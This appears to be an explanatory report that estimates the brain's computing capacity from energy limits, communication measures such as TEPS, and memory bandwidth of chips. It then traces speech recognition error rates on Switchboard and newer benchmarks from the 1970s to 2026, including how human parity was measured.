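The brain runs on about 20 watts, and physics sets a minimum energy for certain operations. Dividing the brain's power by that minimum gives an upper limit on how many of those operations it can perform per second, whatever its neurons and synapses are doing. Communication is another way to measure capacity, because spikes travel along known connections and are easier to count than computations.

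### The minimum cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing information always costs energy. A bit of memory may hold a 0 or a 1. Resetting it to 0, whatever it held before, turns two possible states into one and so lowers the memory's entropy, or disorder. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much as the memory loses, and they gain it as heat. The smallest possible amount is

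energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38e-23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature of the surroundings. At the brain's temperature of 310 kelvin, this comes to about 3e-21 joules.

Ordinary arithmetic erases bits because the answer doesn't reveal the inputs. A computer that adds 5 and 3 and keeps only the 8 can no longer tell whether it started from 6 and 2. Operations like this are irreversible, and Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, calculated how many of them the brain could afford:

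20 watts / 1.3e-21 joules ≈ 1.6e22 irreversible operations per second

Sandberg's value for the energy needed to erase one bit is too low, and would be right only at about −137°C. Carlsmith uses the correct value, 3e-21 joules, and gets 7e21 erased bits per second, a little under half of Sandberg's rate.

### From erased bits to FLOP/s

Converting this limit to FLOP/s requires knowing how many bits each operation erases. An 8-bit addition or multiplication takes in two 8-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least eight bits. Real circuits also erase intermediate results. The most efficient digital multiplier in one comparison erased 8 × n² bits to multiply two n-bit numbers, or 512 bits for 8-bit numbers.

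| Bits erased per operation | Most operations per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7e21 |
| 8 (the least for 8-bit arithmetic) | 9e20 |
| 512 (an efficient 8-bit multiplier) | 1e19 |

These are limits on an ideal computer running on the brain's power supply. They apply to the brain only if its operations resemble a computer's, and Carlsmith extends his bridge analogy to explain why. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar, and the builders of the old bridge used at most 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is brick, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one. If it is steel, the amount of mortar can't be used to work out how many bricks would replace it.

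In theory, a machine can do almost any computation while erasing hardly any information, by keeping enough of it to run each step backwards. Some hard problems require no erasure at all. For example, the product of two primes has only one pair of prime factors, so finding them loses no information, though it may take a computer an enormous number of FLOPs. A brain that worked reversibly could therefore do the equivalent of more than 7e21 FLOP/s without breaking any physical law.

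The experts Carlsmith consulted disagreed about how seriously to take this possibility. The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel expected a useful operation in the brain to erase at least one bit on average, and one FLOP to be enough to replace that operation. Riedel pointed out that perception consists largely of discarding information, as when trillions of photons reaching the eye are reduced to a decision to dodge a rock to the left or the right. Paul Christiano replied that if evolution had access to reversible mechanisms, brains might have relied on them from the start.

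Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, thought the brain might have some nearly reversible processes. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), he suggested that chemical reactions close to equilibrium might do something useful while releasing less heat than the minimum for erasing a bit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation, called researchers "basically clueless" about how the brain's computation works.

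The best argument against a reversible brain is that its known parts waste so much energy. One spike in the cortex releases 1e10 to 1e11 times kT (Boltzmann's constant times temperature) to send what may be a single bit. Reversible hardware would need extremely precise engineering, whereas the brain is warm, has large components and relies on chemicals drifting at random. Carlsmith found this convincing and thought it very unlikely that matching the brain takes more than 7e21 FLOP/s. But he noticed that the argument hardly uses Landauer's principle. If every operation uses far more energy than the minimum, there is no particular reason to divide the brain's power by that minimum.

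### Why the ceiling is so high

The figure of 7e21 is calculated as if the brain used all its energy to erase bits, with each erasure taking the least energy physics allows. But perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes to housekeeping such as making proteins. Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020) records that Riedel expected the brain's real computation to be far below the limit for this reason.

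Using measured costs instead of the theoretical minimum brings the number down enormously. Sandberg reports a calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier in which a signal crossing a synapse costs about 1e-14 joules, more than three million times the minimum for one bit. If half the brain's power went on these signals, it could pay for

10 watts / 1e-14 joules = 1e15 signals per second

Merkle had reached a similar result in 1989. He divided 10 watts by the 5e-15 joules a spike needs to advance one step along an insulated axon, which gave 2e15 steps per second. Both results are near the top of the range for spikes arriving at synapses, and neither measures how much computation a synapse does with each spike.

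One can also estimate how much information the brain actually loses. In one simple model of a neural network, each spike destroys about one bit of information about the network's earlier state. Sandberg assumes 100 billion neurons that each fire once per second and gets 1e11 bits per second. *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) assumes 10 spikes per neuron per second and puts the minimum at 1e12 bits per second and the maximum, for a brain running on 10 watts, at 3e21, which is too wide a range to serve as an estimate.

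The energy ceiling helps only in judging the highest estimates. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that simulating the chemicals inside every neuron takes 1e25 FLOP/s, over a thousand times as many operations as the brain could perform irreversibly. Unless the brain computes reversibly on a huge scale, most of that work would therefore go into imitating its physics on unsuitable hardware. Estimates around 1e21 are too close to the ceiling to be ruled out.

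### How the cortex spends its energy

Another problem with using the brain's power use to measure computation is that most of the power goes to other things. In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, Levy and Calvert (2021) estimated the energy used for communication and computation separately. They counted spikes and transmitter release as communication, and combining inputs until a neuron fires as computation. The abstract of an earlier version, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, gives 3.5 watts for long-distance communication and 0.1 watts for computation. The familiar figure of 20 watts refers to the energy in the glucose that reaches the whole brain.

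Applying Landauer's principle to only 0.1 watts would lower the limit for the cortex to about 3e19 erased bits per second. Levy and Calvert find that a neuron's computation uses about 1e8 times the physical minimum energy per bit, so even this limit overstates the cortex's capacity.

The exact split of energy between computation and communication is not settled. In the first version of the work, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (Levy and Calvert, 2020), computation used 0.2 watts and communication a little over 20 times as much. The split also depends on how one separates the two, since a neuron relies on communication for the inputs it combines. But only a very large revision of the energy budget would make computation the larger share.

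The 2020 version also estimates that each neuron produces more than 7 bits of information per second, or about 1e11 bits per second for the cortex's 16 billion neurons. However, 1e11 FLOP/s would not necessarily be enough, because a neuron with 8,000 synapses, each receiving 0.16 spikes per second, has to add up about 1,300 inputs per second to produce those few bits.

Computer chips can also use far more energy moving data than computing with it. According to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers can take about 20 femtojoules (2e-14 joules), while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much.

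### Traversed edges per second

If brains and computers both use more resources on communication than on anything else, it makes sense to compare them by how much they communicate. In 2015 AI Impacts proposed using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure from a supercomputer benchmark called Graph 500. The computer builds a large random network of points (nodes) joined by links (edges). From a starting node, it visits all the neighbours, then all their neighbours, and so on until it has reached every node it can. It runs this search from 64 starting nodes. The search involves hardly any arithmetic, and the computer spends nearly all its time looking up where each link leads and passing messages between processors.

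A brain can't run this benchmark, but it is already a network, with neurons as nodes and synapses as edges. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* counts each spike that arrives at a synapse as one traversed edge:

1.8e14 to 3.2e14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18e14 to 6.4e14 TEPS

The communication estimate for the brain is the synapse formula with one operation per spike, so an error in the firing rate changes it and the computation estimate by the same factor. AI Impacts describes the communication estimate as relatively independent of those based on computation, but the only new information is about the machine, because the benchmark measures how fast a real computer moves data, which FLOP/s ratings leave out.

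The Sequoia supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory held the record at the time, at 2.3e13 TEPS. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) therefore estimated that the brain was one to thirty times as powerful as the best supercomputer. Renting as much performance as the brain's would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 per hour. Grace guessed that prices would fall tenfold every four years, which would bring the cost to $100 per hour between about 2022 and 2029.

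The two networks differ in ways that could affect the comparison. The largest benchmark network had about twenty times as many nodes as the brain has neurons, but each node had only 32 links on average, so the brain has five to nine times as many links in total. The benchmark's links are also random, which makes them hard for a computer to follow because the next node may be stored anywhere, while most of the brain's connections are probably more local. McCaslin (2018) estimated for AI Impacts that long-range fibres make up about 20% of the total length of the brain's wiring.

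A bigger question is whether to count each synapse separately. Christiano instead counted each spike once, at about 10 bits, and estimated that the brain sends 1e11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 1e9 across the whole brain. A single V100 chip reads 1e12 bytes per second from its memory and exchanges 3e11 with other chips, so its capacity is well above the brain's by this measure. The brain does much better in traversed edges per second (TEPS) because one spike reaches thousands of synapses, and a computer simulating this has to update each receiving neuron separately. TEPS is the better guide for someone who wants to copy the brain's network, while Christiano's measure is closer to how much information the brain sends.

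### Converting TEPS to FLOP/s

AI Impacts found that eight leading supercomputers all had roughly 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS. If the brain has the same balance between arithmetic and communication, its capacity is

0.18e14 to 6.4e14 TEPS × 500 to 600 ≈ 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s

The method assumes that good engineers, and presumably evolution, don't waste resources on arithmetic units that sit idle waiting for data. Carlsmith compares it to judging a cook's cheesecake filling by the crust. But the ratio of 500 to 600 reflects how people built supercomputers around 2015, and it can change without any change in the brain. Chips' arithmetic has since sped up much more than their communication, so repeating the method with newer machines would probably give a higher figure for the brain.

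Estimates of the brain's computing power also depend on whether one starts from communication or memory. Christiano counts bytes and finds that the brain communicates less than a V100, which suggests that it computes no more than the V100's 1e14 FLOP/s. But storing 1e14 to 1e15 synapses at a byte each would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which suggests 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s.

### The comparison with current chips

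The Rubin GPU's memory gives a rough idea of how today's hardware compares. To follow a connection, a program has to read which neuron it leads to and how strong it is. Picking out one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, or five bytes in practice, and the strength takes perhaps one more. At 19.2 terabytes per second, a Rubin GPU could read

19.2e12 / 6 ≈ 3.2e12 connections per second

On paper, seven of these chips match Sequoia's record, and between 6 and 200 match the brain. Real performance would be much lower, because memory reaches full speed only when a program reads long runs of neighbouring bytes, and following connections means jumping around in memory. The chips would also have to send spikes to one another.

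Storing the connections takes many more chips than reading them. At six bytes each, 1.8e14 to 3.2e14 connections take up about 1,100 to 1,900 terabytes, which is the memory of 3,800 to 6,700 Rubin GPUs. Large AI data centres have more chips than that, so the hardware for a network of this size now exists, although it costs far more than Moravec's $1,000.

### Memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, already holds back language models, and it is a bigger obstacle for a network with as many connections as the brain. Take an artificial network with 1.8e14 parameters of one byte each, and suppose that a single Rubin GPU had enough memory to hold it. One pass through the network would take

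arithmetic: 2 × 1.8e14 / 4e15 FLOP/s ≈ 0.09 seconds

reading the parameters: 1.8e14 / 19.2e12 bytes per second ≈ 9 seconds

A person can recognise about ten images a second, so a network that needs nine seconds per pass cannot replace a person at this task, however fast the chip does arithmetic.

Spreading the network over 625 Rubin GPUs, the number needed to hold its parameters, solves the problem. Each GPU then has to read only its own 288 gigabytes, so a pass could take as little as 15 milliseconds. But together the GPUs can do 2.5e18 FLOP/s, 2,500 times the 1e15 that Carlsmith thought was probably enough, and the owner has to buy all that computing power to get the memory. The brain avoids this because each synapse stores and uses its strength in the same place.

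Memory and communication have also limited brain simulations. *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022) describes a model with 1.5 billion neurons that needed 100 GPUs when each neuron had 100 synapses and 1,000 GPUs when each had 1,000. The extra synapses needed more memory and therefore more GPUs, which spent more time communicating. The largest of these networks had under 1% of the brain's synapses. When Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation the size of a human brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synapses, so his program recomputed the wiring at every time step.

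A commenter on the blog post *brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know* argues that about 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 instances of a single brain-sized network, at about a kilowatt each. Running many instances at once makes each one far cheaper, as it does for language models, but a single instance could not run alone on its share of the machine.

### Operations per watt

Estimates of how much more efficient the brain is than a computer depend on how much computation the brain is thought to do. In 2015 the physicist Lawrence Krauss wrote that a computer matching the human mind would need more than 10 terawatts, over half of humanity's power consumption, and that closing the gap would take about 120 years. Sandberg calculated that, at the efficiency of an average computer of the time, this power implied 4e20 operations per second. If 1e15 FLOP/s is enough, ten V100s could provide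 it using 3 kilowatts, about 150 times what the brain uses.

Olin-Ammentorp (2025), in *More than MACs*, compared efficiency directly. (A MAC is a multiply-and-add pair.) He assumed that the brain has 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, that neurons fire 0.7 times per second on average, and that each spike arriving at a synapse is one operation:

1e14 to 1e15 × 0.7 / 20 watts = 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per second per watt

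Most of the 170 AI chips and systems in a survey fell below even the lower figure, though some that use 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approached or exceeded it. Olin-Ammentorp expects the gap to shrink and perhaps disappear within a decade.

The upper figure is probably too high, since tissue samples support at most about 4e14 synapses, which would give 14 trillion. The assumption of one operation per spike matters more. If a synapse does the equivalent of 100 operations with each spike, the brain is 100 times as efficient as calculated here, and no chip in the survey is close to that efficiency.

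Olin-Ammentorp also compared the energy used per word, which avoids counting the brain's operations. People speak at about 200 words per minute, so a 20-watt brain uses about 6 joules per word. Counting two tokens per word, twelve language models running on NVIDIA's H100 and B200 chips used less than that. The brain's figure includes the energy for everything else it does while talking, such as seeing and keeping the body alive. Olin-Ammentorp argues that this is fair because a brain can't switch those functions off.

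The models' advantage depends on serving many users at once. The energy per token is roughly

m + k / b

where b is the number of requests the chip handles together, k is the energy needed to load the parameters once, and m is the energy each extra request adds. With a single user, the whole of k falls on one token. A brain stays efficient while following a single conversation.

The brain keeps learning as it works, whereas developers use most of the energy for a model's learning in advance. A human body uses about 100 watts, or some 22 megawatt-hours over 25 years. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a language model with 10 billion parameters, a small model by 2026 standards, takes about the same amount of energy.

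## Speech recognition from the 1970s to 2026: error rates and human comparison

In 1995 a leading speech recogniser had an error rate of 43% on recorded telephone conversations. By 2017 the best systems were down to about 5%, close to what professional transcribers achieved. Progress was uneven, and in 2010 some people thought it had stopped for good.

### Word error rate

To score a recogniser, a program lines up its transcript with a reference transcript that a person has checked. It then counts the wrong words (substitutions), missing words (deletions) and added words (insertions):

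word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* illustrates the formula with the sentence "the cat sat on the mat". If a machine transcribes this as "the fat cat sat in the", it has added "fat", replaced "on" with "in" and left out "mat". That makes three errors in six words, or a rate of 50%. Because added words count as errors, the rate can exceed 100%.

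The formula counts all words equally, although some matter much more than others. Shmyrev (2010), in *No More Word Error Rate*, relayed the example of a voicemail transcribed by Google's software, which turned "bolting back to Evans" into "old thing. Back evidence." The software got 17 of the 26 words right, an error rate of at least 35%, but a reader could hardly have worked out what the caller wanted.

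### From Harpy to dictation software

The early systems had small vocabularies and handled easy tasks. Harpy, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University completed in 1976, could recognise 1,011 words. *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014) credits it with introducing beam search, in which the program pursues only the most promising guesses at a sentence. Reddy, who led the group, predicted in 1976 that a $20,000 machine would recognise connected speech within ten years. It took longer, but the eventual systems cost much less.

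Sphinx, from the same university, followed in 1987. Earlier recognisers worked best for speakers whose voices they had been trained on, but Sphinx could handle strangers because its developers had trained it on recordings of many people. Its successor, Sphinx-II, had the highest accuracy in a 1992 evaluation funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Sphinx-II ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal processing, together about a millionth of Moravec's estimate for the brain.

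By the 1990s most recognisers worked in the same basic way. They cut the recording into overlapping windows of about 25 milliseconds, starting a new one every 10 milliseconds, and measured the frequencies in each. An acoustic model estimated how well each window fitted each possible speech sound. A language model estimated how likely the words were to follow one another, using counts from large collections of text. The program then searched for the word sequence with the best combined score. For example, the language model would favour "serve as the inspiration" over the similar-sounding "serve as the installation", because the first phrase is about ten times as common.

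Dictation products developed alongside the research systems. In 1985 software from Kurzweil's company knew 1,000 words, and users had to pause after each one. Dragon NaturallySpeaking accepted normal continuous speech in 1997. By then dictation programs had such large vocabularies that users no longer noticed missing words. Baker, who led Dragon's development, and his two co-authors write in the 2014 history that Dragon's algorithms were no more accurate than those of its rivals. Its developers had simplified them until they gave good results in real time on an ordinary desktop computer.

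Dictation is an easy form of speech recognition because one cooperative person speaks clearly into a nearby microphone. Around 2010 a columnist for Scientific American praised dictation software but said it still couldn't transcribe phone calls and interviews.

### Why the record is not a single curve

Whenever recognisers became good at one kind of speech, the agencies funding the research moved on to a harder kind. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) describes how the DARPA tests began with a small vocabulary and a tightly controlled grammar. The tests then moved to people reading the *Wall Street Journal* aloud, then to news broadcasts, and then to telephone conversations, in which people hesitate, correct themselves and trail off.

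A chart of the lowest error rate on each year's newest test would therefore jump upwards every few years, even though the technology was improving. Huang and colleagues avoid this by drawing a separate line for each task from 1988 onwards. Similarly, Harpy's and Sphinx's scores on small vocabularies are weak evidence of how well they would have recognised speech on a phone call.

The longest record of error rates on one kind of speech comes from Switchboard, a collection of phone calls between strangers discussing an assigned topic. Since 2000, the usual test has been 2.1 hours of these calls with 40 speakers, often alongside 1.6 hours from CallHome, a collection of calls between friends and relatives.

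| Year | System | Word error rate on Switchboard |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | IBM | 43% (earlier set of calls) |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% |
| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% (later set of calls) |
| Early 2010s | First deep networks, several laboratories | 12% to 14% |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.9%, later revised to 5.8% |
| March 2017 | IBM | 5.5% |
| August 2017 | Microsoft | 5.1% |
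| 2020 | IBM | 4.7% |
| 2021 | IBM | 4.3% |

The figures up to 2015 come from *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015). The 5.1% figure comes from *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2017), and the 4.7% figure comes from *Single headed attention based sequence-to-sequence model* (Tüske, Saon and colleagues, 2020).

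Until about 2010, a recogniser's acoustic model described each speech sound with a statistical formula called a Gaussian mixture. The deep networks in the table replaced that formula. Researchers at the University of Toronto and Microsoft showed that a neural network with many layers worked better, and within a few years several laboratories had beaten IBM's 2004 score with much simpler systems.

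### The plateau of the 2000s

Just before those results appeared, the journalist Robert Fortner (2010) declared speech recognition dead in *Rest in Peas*. He wrote that accuracy had "topped out at 80%" in 2001, that more data or computing power had made no difference, and that researchers at Carnegie Mellon found the situation unchanged in 2006. People could reach 98%, so machines made ten times as many errors. DARPA had moved its funding elsewhere, and the government institute that ran the tests had stopped measuring conversational speech.

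Fortner thought the cause was fundamental. Many phrases sound the same, such as "recognize speech" and "wreck a nice beach", and a listener chooses between them by knowing what the speaker is likely to mean. A recogniser only had statistics about which words usually go together. Those statistics fail most often on rare words, which tend to carry the meaning of a sentence. He argued that collecting more text couldn't fix this, because there are too many possible sentences (he cited an estimate of 10 to the power of 570). Fortner concluded that speech recognition would require artificial intelligence, rather than lead to it as researchers had once hoped.

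The essay spread widely. *Whatever Happened to Voice Recognition?*, a post on the popular programming blog Coding Horror, repeated its main claims. The economics blog EconLog (2010) used it against the crossing-lines argument. EconLog said that raw computer power is not enough to solve complex problems, and that it was silly to expect a simulated brain once computers had as many logic gates as the brain has neurons.

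People who worked on speech recognition objected that Fortner had mixed up different tasks. Jeff Foley of Nuance, which by then owned Dragon, wrote that dictation into a close microphone was well above 80% accurate and that Dragon had never claimed to transcribe conversations between several people (comment quoted by kmaclean, 2010, on a forum for open-source speech software). He also disputed Fortner's statement that the core technology dated from the 1950s and 1960s, because Dragon depended on a newer technique, the hidden Markov model, which treats speech as the observable result of a sequence of hidden states.

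Roberto Pieraccini, chief technology officer of SpeechCycle, replied in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet*. He agreed that DARPA had cut some projects in 2001, but said this was mostly because its priorities changed after the attacks of 11 September. DARPA later funded a large programme for interpreting speech and text in several languages. He added that if universities kept teaching the subject, "some smart kid from a university somewhere" would find a better method.

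Mark Bahner, an EconLog reader, checked the chart behind the essay. The Switchboard line that Fortner reproduced ended in 2002, so it could not show any later improvement. Fortner left out another line for conversational speech, which ran to 2004 and was still falling.

The later record supports Bahner. IBM's error rate of 15.2% in 2004 was already well below the 19.3% of 2000, and the difference probably understates the improvement because the 2004 calls were harder. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) reports that the same network had an error rate of 7.7% on the 2000 calls and 10.8% on the 2004 calls. Fortner also exaggerated the gap between machines and people. Transcribers later tested on the 2000 calls had error rates of 5% to 6%, so machines during the plateau he described were making about three or four times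 as many errors as people, not ten times as many.

Progress was indeed slow between 2004 and the arrival of deep networks, and he was right that the existing approach was reaching its limits. But he was wrong to think that only a machine with human-like understanding could do better, and Pieraccini's guess about a university turned out to be closer. The error rate on Switchboard fell to 8.0% within five years of the essay and below 6% within seven, using networks that were not generally intelligent.

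### How researchers measured the human error rate

For years, papers gave the human error rate on Switchboard as 4%. *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription* (Stolcke and Droppo, 2017) traced this figure to a 1997 article that cited only a "personal communication", with no data. Microsoft's researchers therefore needed their own figure before they could claim to have matched human accuracy.

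They already paid an outside company to transcribe recordings every week. One week they added the Switchboard and CallHome test calls to the pile without telling the transcribers. As usual, one person wrote a transcript and a second listened again and corrected it. The result was an error rate of 5.9% on Switchboard and 11.3% on CallHome. Microsoft's system had 5.8% and 11.0%, a difference too small to be statistically significant. (Speech Technology's *Speech Recognition Nears Human Accuracy* gives the machine 5.9%, the figure Microsoft first announced in October 2016.)

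IBM's researchers suspected that people could do better, and asked the transcription company Appen to try. Appen chose three transcribers based on their past work, taught them the conventions of the reference transcripts and had a fourth, more senior person check everything. The first pass alone took 12 to 14 hours per hour of audio.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers, two ordinary passes | 5.9% | 11.3% |
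| Appen's three transcribers, before checking | 5.3% to 6.1% | 6.9% to 8.7% |
| Appen's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1% to 5.6% | 6.8% to 7.8% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| IBM's system, 2020 | 4.7% | 7.8% |

IBM used the error rates of its best transcriber, after checking, as the human benchmark: 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. No system had yet reached parity by that standard, and Saon and colleagues called parity on CallHome "a distant dream". Microsoft reached 5.1% on Switchboard five months later. IBM's 2020 system was only one percentage point above the benchmark on CallHome.

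The two human figures for CallHome differ so much mainly because Microsoft's transcribers left out more words. They missed "I" 73 times, compared with 20 for the best of IBM's transcribers, from Appen. Microsoft's transcribers also heard each snippet on its own, as the machine did, while Appen's could listen to the whole conversation and get used to the speakers. Which comparison is fairer depends on the question, since Microsoft's shows that a machine could replace an ordinary paid transcription service in 2016, while IBM's uses a human figure closer to what a person can do with time and context.

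On a similar set of calls from 2003, careful transcribers disagreed with one another on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, and people working quickly disagreed on 9.6%. The quick transcribers disagreed more because much of conversation is hard to make out on first hearing, and people in a hurry skip stutters and half-finished words. According to *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019), 95% of the disagreements between careful transcribers are judgement calls about contractions, stumbles and fast or difficult speech. Nobody can settle these by listening again, and the reference transcript is itself one person's judgement.

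The human error rate also depends on the kind of speech. The same paper quotes 0.1% for strings of digits and about 1.3% to 6.3% for English broadcasts, interviews and meetings. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that Deep Speech 2, the system Drexler used to estimate the brain's capacity, was competitive with people on read English, which is a much easier test than Switchboard.

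### Which errors people and machines make

Stolcke and Droppo compared the transcripts from Microsoft's experiment word by word. People and the machine mostly got the same short words wrong, confusing "was" with "is" or "a" with "the", and dropping "I" and "it". They also tended to make more errors on the same speakers, with a correlation between human and machine error rates of 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome.

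The machine made one kind of mistake much more often than the human transcribers did. On Switchboard, it wrote "uh-huh" for "uh" 29 times, and the human transcribers did so four times. The two sound alike, but speakers use "uh" to ask the other person to wait and "uh-huh" to encourage them to go on, so a listener who is following the conversation rarely confuses them.

The researchers then set up an informal game at a speech conference. Visitors saw the reference transcript for one utterance and two differing transcripts, one by a human and one by a machine, and had to identify the human's. They were right in 188 of 353 tries (53%), hardly better than guessing, although most had some background in speech processing.

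A more serious worry about the parity claim was that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the training recordings. The IBM researchers thought their system had an unfair advantage because it had memorised those voices. Stolcke and Droppo found that Microsoft's system had an error rate of 7.5% on the four new speakers and 5.9% on the rest. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on anybody's voice, also did worse on those four, at 7.7% compared with 6.0%. The four were apparently harder to understand, though four speakers are too few to settle the matter.

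### The faults in the test itself

Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury wrote in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (2021) that they were practically reaching the limit of Switchboard. Faria, Janin and colleagues showed in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) that part of this limit came from the scoring. They hired a linguist to correct the reference transcripts. Most of the errors came from a script that had expanded every contraction, so that "I'm" became "I am" whatever the speaker had said. With corrected references and fairer rules for words like "uh-huh", the error rate of IBM's best system dropped from a published 4.3% to 2.3%.

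They also bought transcripts from commercial services and scored them the same way. The two better human services had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%, and two others, which did not label the speakers, had about 12% and 13%. Commercial recognisers had error rates of 4.5% to 9.7% when given whole calls. The best recogniser was about as accurate as the best human service and cost 3.3 cents per minute instead of $2.75.

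IBM's system made about half as many errors as any of the human transcribers. It had the advantage of receiving the calls already cut into utterances, and its training data included most of the speakers. Much of the human error consisted of omitted words, which a customer may not mind. If only the words in each transcript are counted, the system's lead was smaller, with 98.1% correct compared with 97.2% to 97.5% for the transcribers.

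### The best results of 2025 and 2026

Developers now mostly report scores on collections of more varied recordings, a change that OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, helped to cause. Whisper handles up to 99 languages and anyone can download it, so it has become a common baseline.

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests systems on short English clips from audiobooks, meetings, talks, company earnings calls and the European Parliament. In March 2026, a model from the company Cohere had the lowest average error rate among 86 systems, 5.42%, while Large v3, a later version of Whisper, had 7.44%. The task now needs little hardware. On a single NVIDIA A100, a chip from 2020, Large v3 transcribed 146 seconds of audio per second and Cohere's model transcribed 525, with each processing many clips at once.

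Error rates are lower on the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. In early 2026 ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 led it with 2.3%, according to The Decoder's *ElevenLabs and Google dominate Artificial Analysis updated speech to text benchmark*. Second, at 2.9%, was Gemini 3 Pro, a general-purpose model that Google had not trained specifically to transcribe. Its result fits Fortner's idea that understanding language helps, although the specialised Scribe v2 was more accurate. In September the Chinese start-up StepFun took first place with 1.7%, down from 4.7% for its previous model (24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026)).

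A score of 1.7% sounds far better than any human figure for Switchboard, but the recordings are easier. Half of the index consists of people talking to voice assistants, as Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* explains, and the rest comes from parliamentary speeches and earnings calls with cleaned-up reference transcripts. The same system can look very different on different tests:

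| | Artificial Analysis index, early 2026 | Short English clips | Long English recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 | 2.3% | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Whisper Large v3 | 4.2% | 7.4% | 11.2% |

Speech recognition in other languages has caught up surprisingly well. Microsoft's newest model averages a 5.2% error rate over 60 languages on FLEURS, a set of sentences read aloud, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026).

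### Accents, noise and several speakers

Switchboard was a narrow basis for a claim about human-level speech recognition. In *Speech Recognition Is Not Solved* (2017), the speech researcher Awni Hannun pointed out that its callers were all native English speakers, and that recognisers worked for some people most of the time. In *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021), Hannun wrote that machines had outperformed professional transcribers on the two most popular tests, but that people still understood speech better in most settings. Listeners can use the topic, what was said earlier and the speaker's lip movements, none of which are available to a machine given a ten-second clip.

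Microsoft's 2016 speech recogniser could do badly when a second person spoke at one end of a phone call, because it assumed there was only one speaker at each end. In two of the CallHome calls, someone else joined in briefly, and the system's error rates for those people were 37.5% and 64.7%.

Long recordings with several speakers are still harder than short clips. Cohere's model, which did best on short clips, had an error rate of 9.7% on long recordings such as interviews and earnings calls. An NVIDIA model's error rate rose from 5.6% on short clips to 11.2% on long recordings. Srivastav and colleagues suggest that the difference comes partly from how systems split up long audio and handle hesitations, not just from the extra speakers. Their averages combine noisy and quiet recordings, so they don't show how much noise raises the error rate.

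Results for accents and less widely recorded languages vary more. In February 2026 the Indian company Sarvam reported an error rate of about 19.3% for its own model on the ten most popular languages in a test of Indian speech, and higher rates for Gemini 3 Pro and Scribe v2. *Saaras V3 beats Gemini, GPT-4o on Indian speech benchmarks, says Sarvam AI* (Shivam, 2026) reports that Sarvam's model also led on a test of Indian-accented English. Error rates on Switchboard were near 20% in 2000. People would not necessarily do much better than the models on Indian speech, because accented speech can be difficult for human transcribers too. A fair comparison would test people and models on the same recordings.

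A recogniser with a low word error rate can still get important details wrong. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) tested recognisers on 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 details such as phone numbers, file paths and email addresses. Whisper Large v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet both had word error rates near 10%, but Whisper got 87% of the details right and Parakeet 79%.

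## How much of the progress in speech recognition came from hardware

Most of the improvement in speech recognition since the 1990s would have been impossible without faster hardware. But faster hardware alone seems to have done little for the old methods, and the biggest gains came from new methods that needed a great deal of computation and recorded speech. Nobody can attribute a fixed percentage of the progress to hardware, although experiments show how much some causes mattered when others stayed the same.

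### Three explanations of the progress

Moravec argued in 1998 that AI programs tend to improve at the same pace as the computers available to researchers. Most of his evidence came from robot vision. A computer running at 1 MIPS could track a white line, one at 10 MIPS could follow a complex grey patch, and one at 100 MIPS could follow a road. He thought speech recognition fitted the same pattern and gave Sphinx-II as his example.

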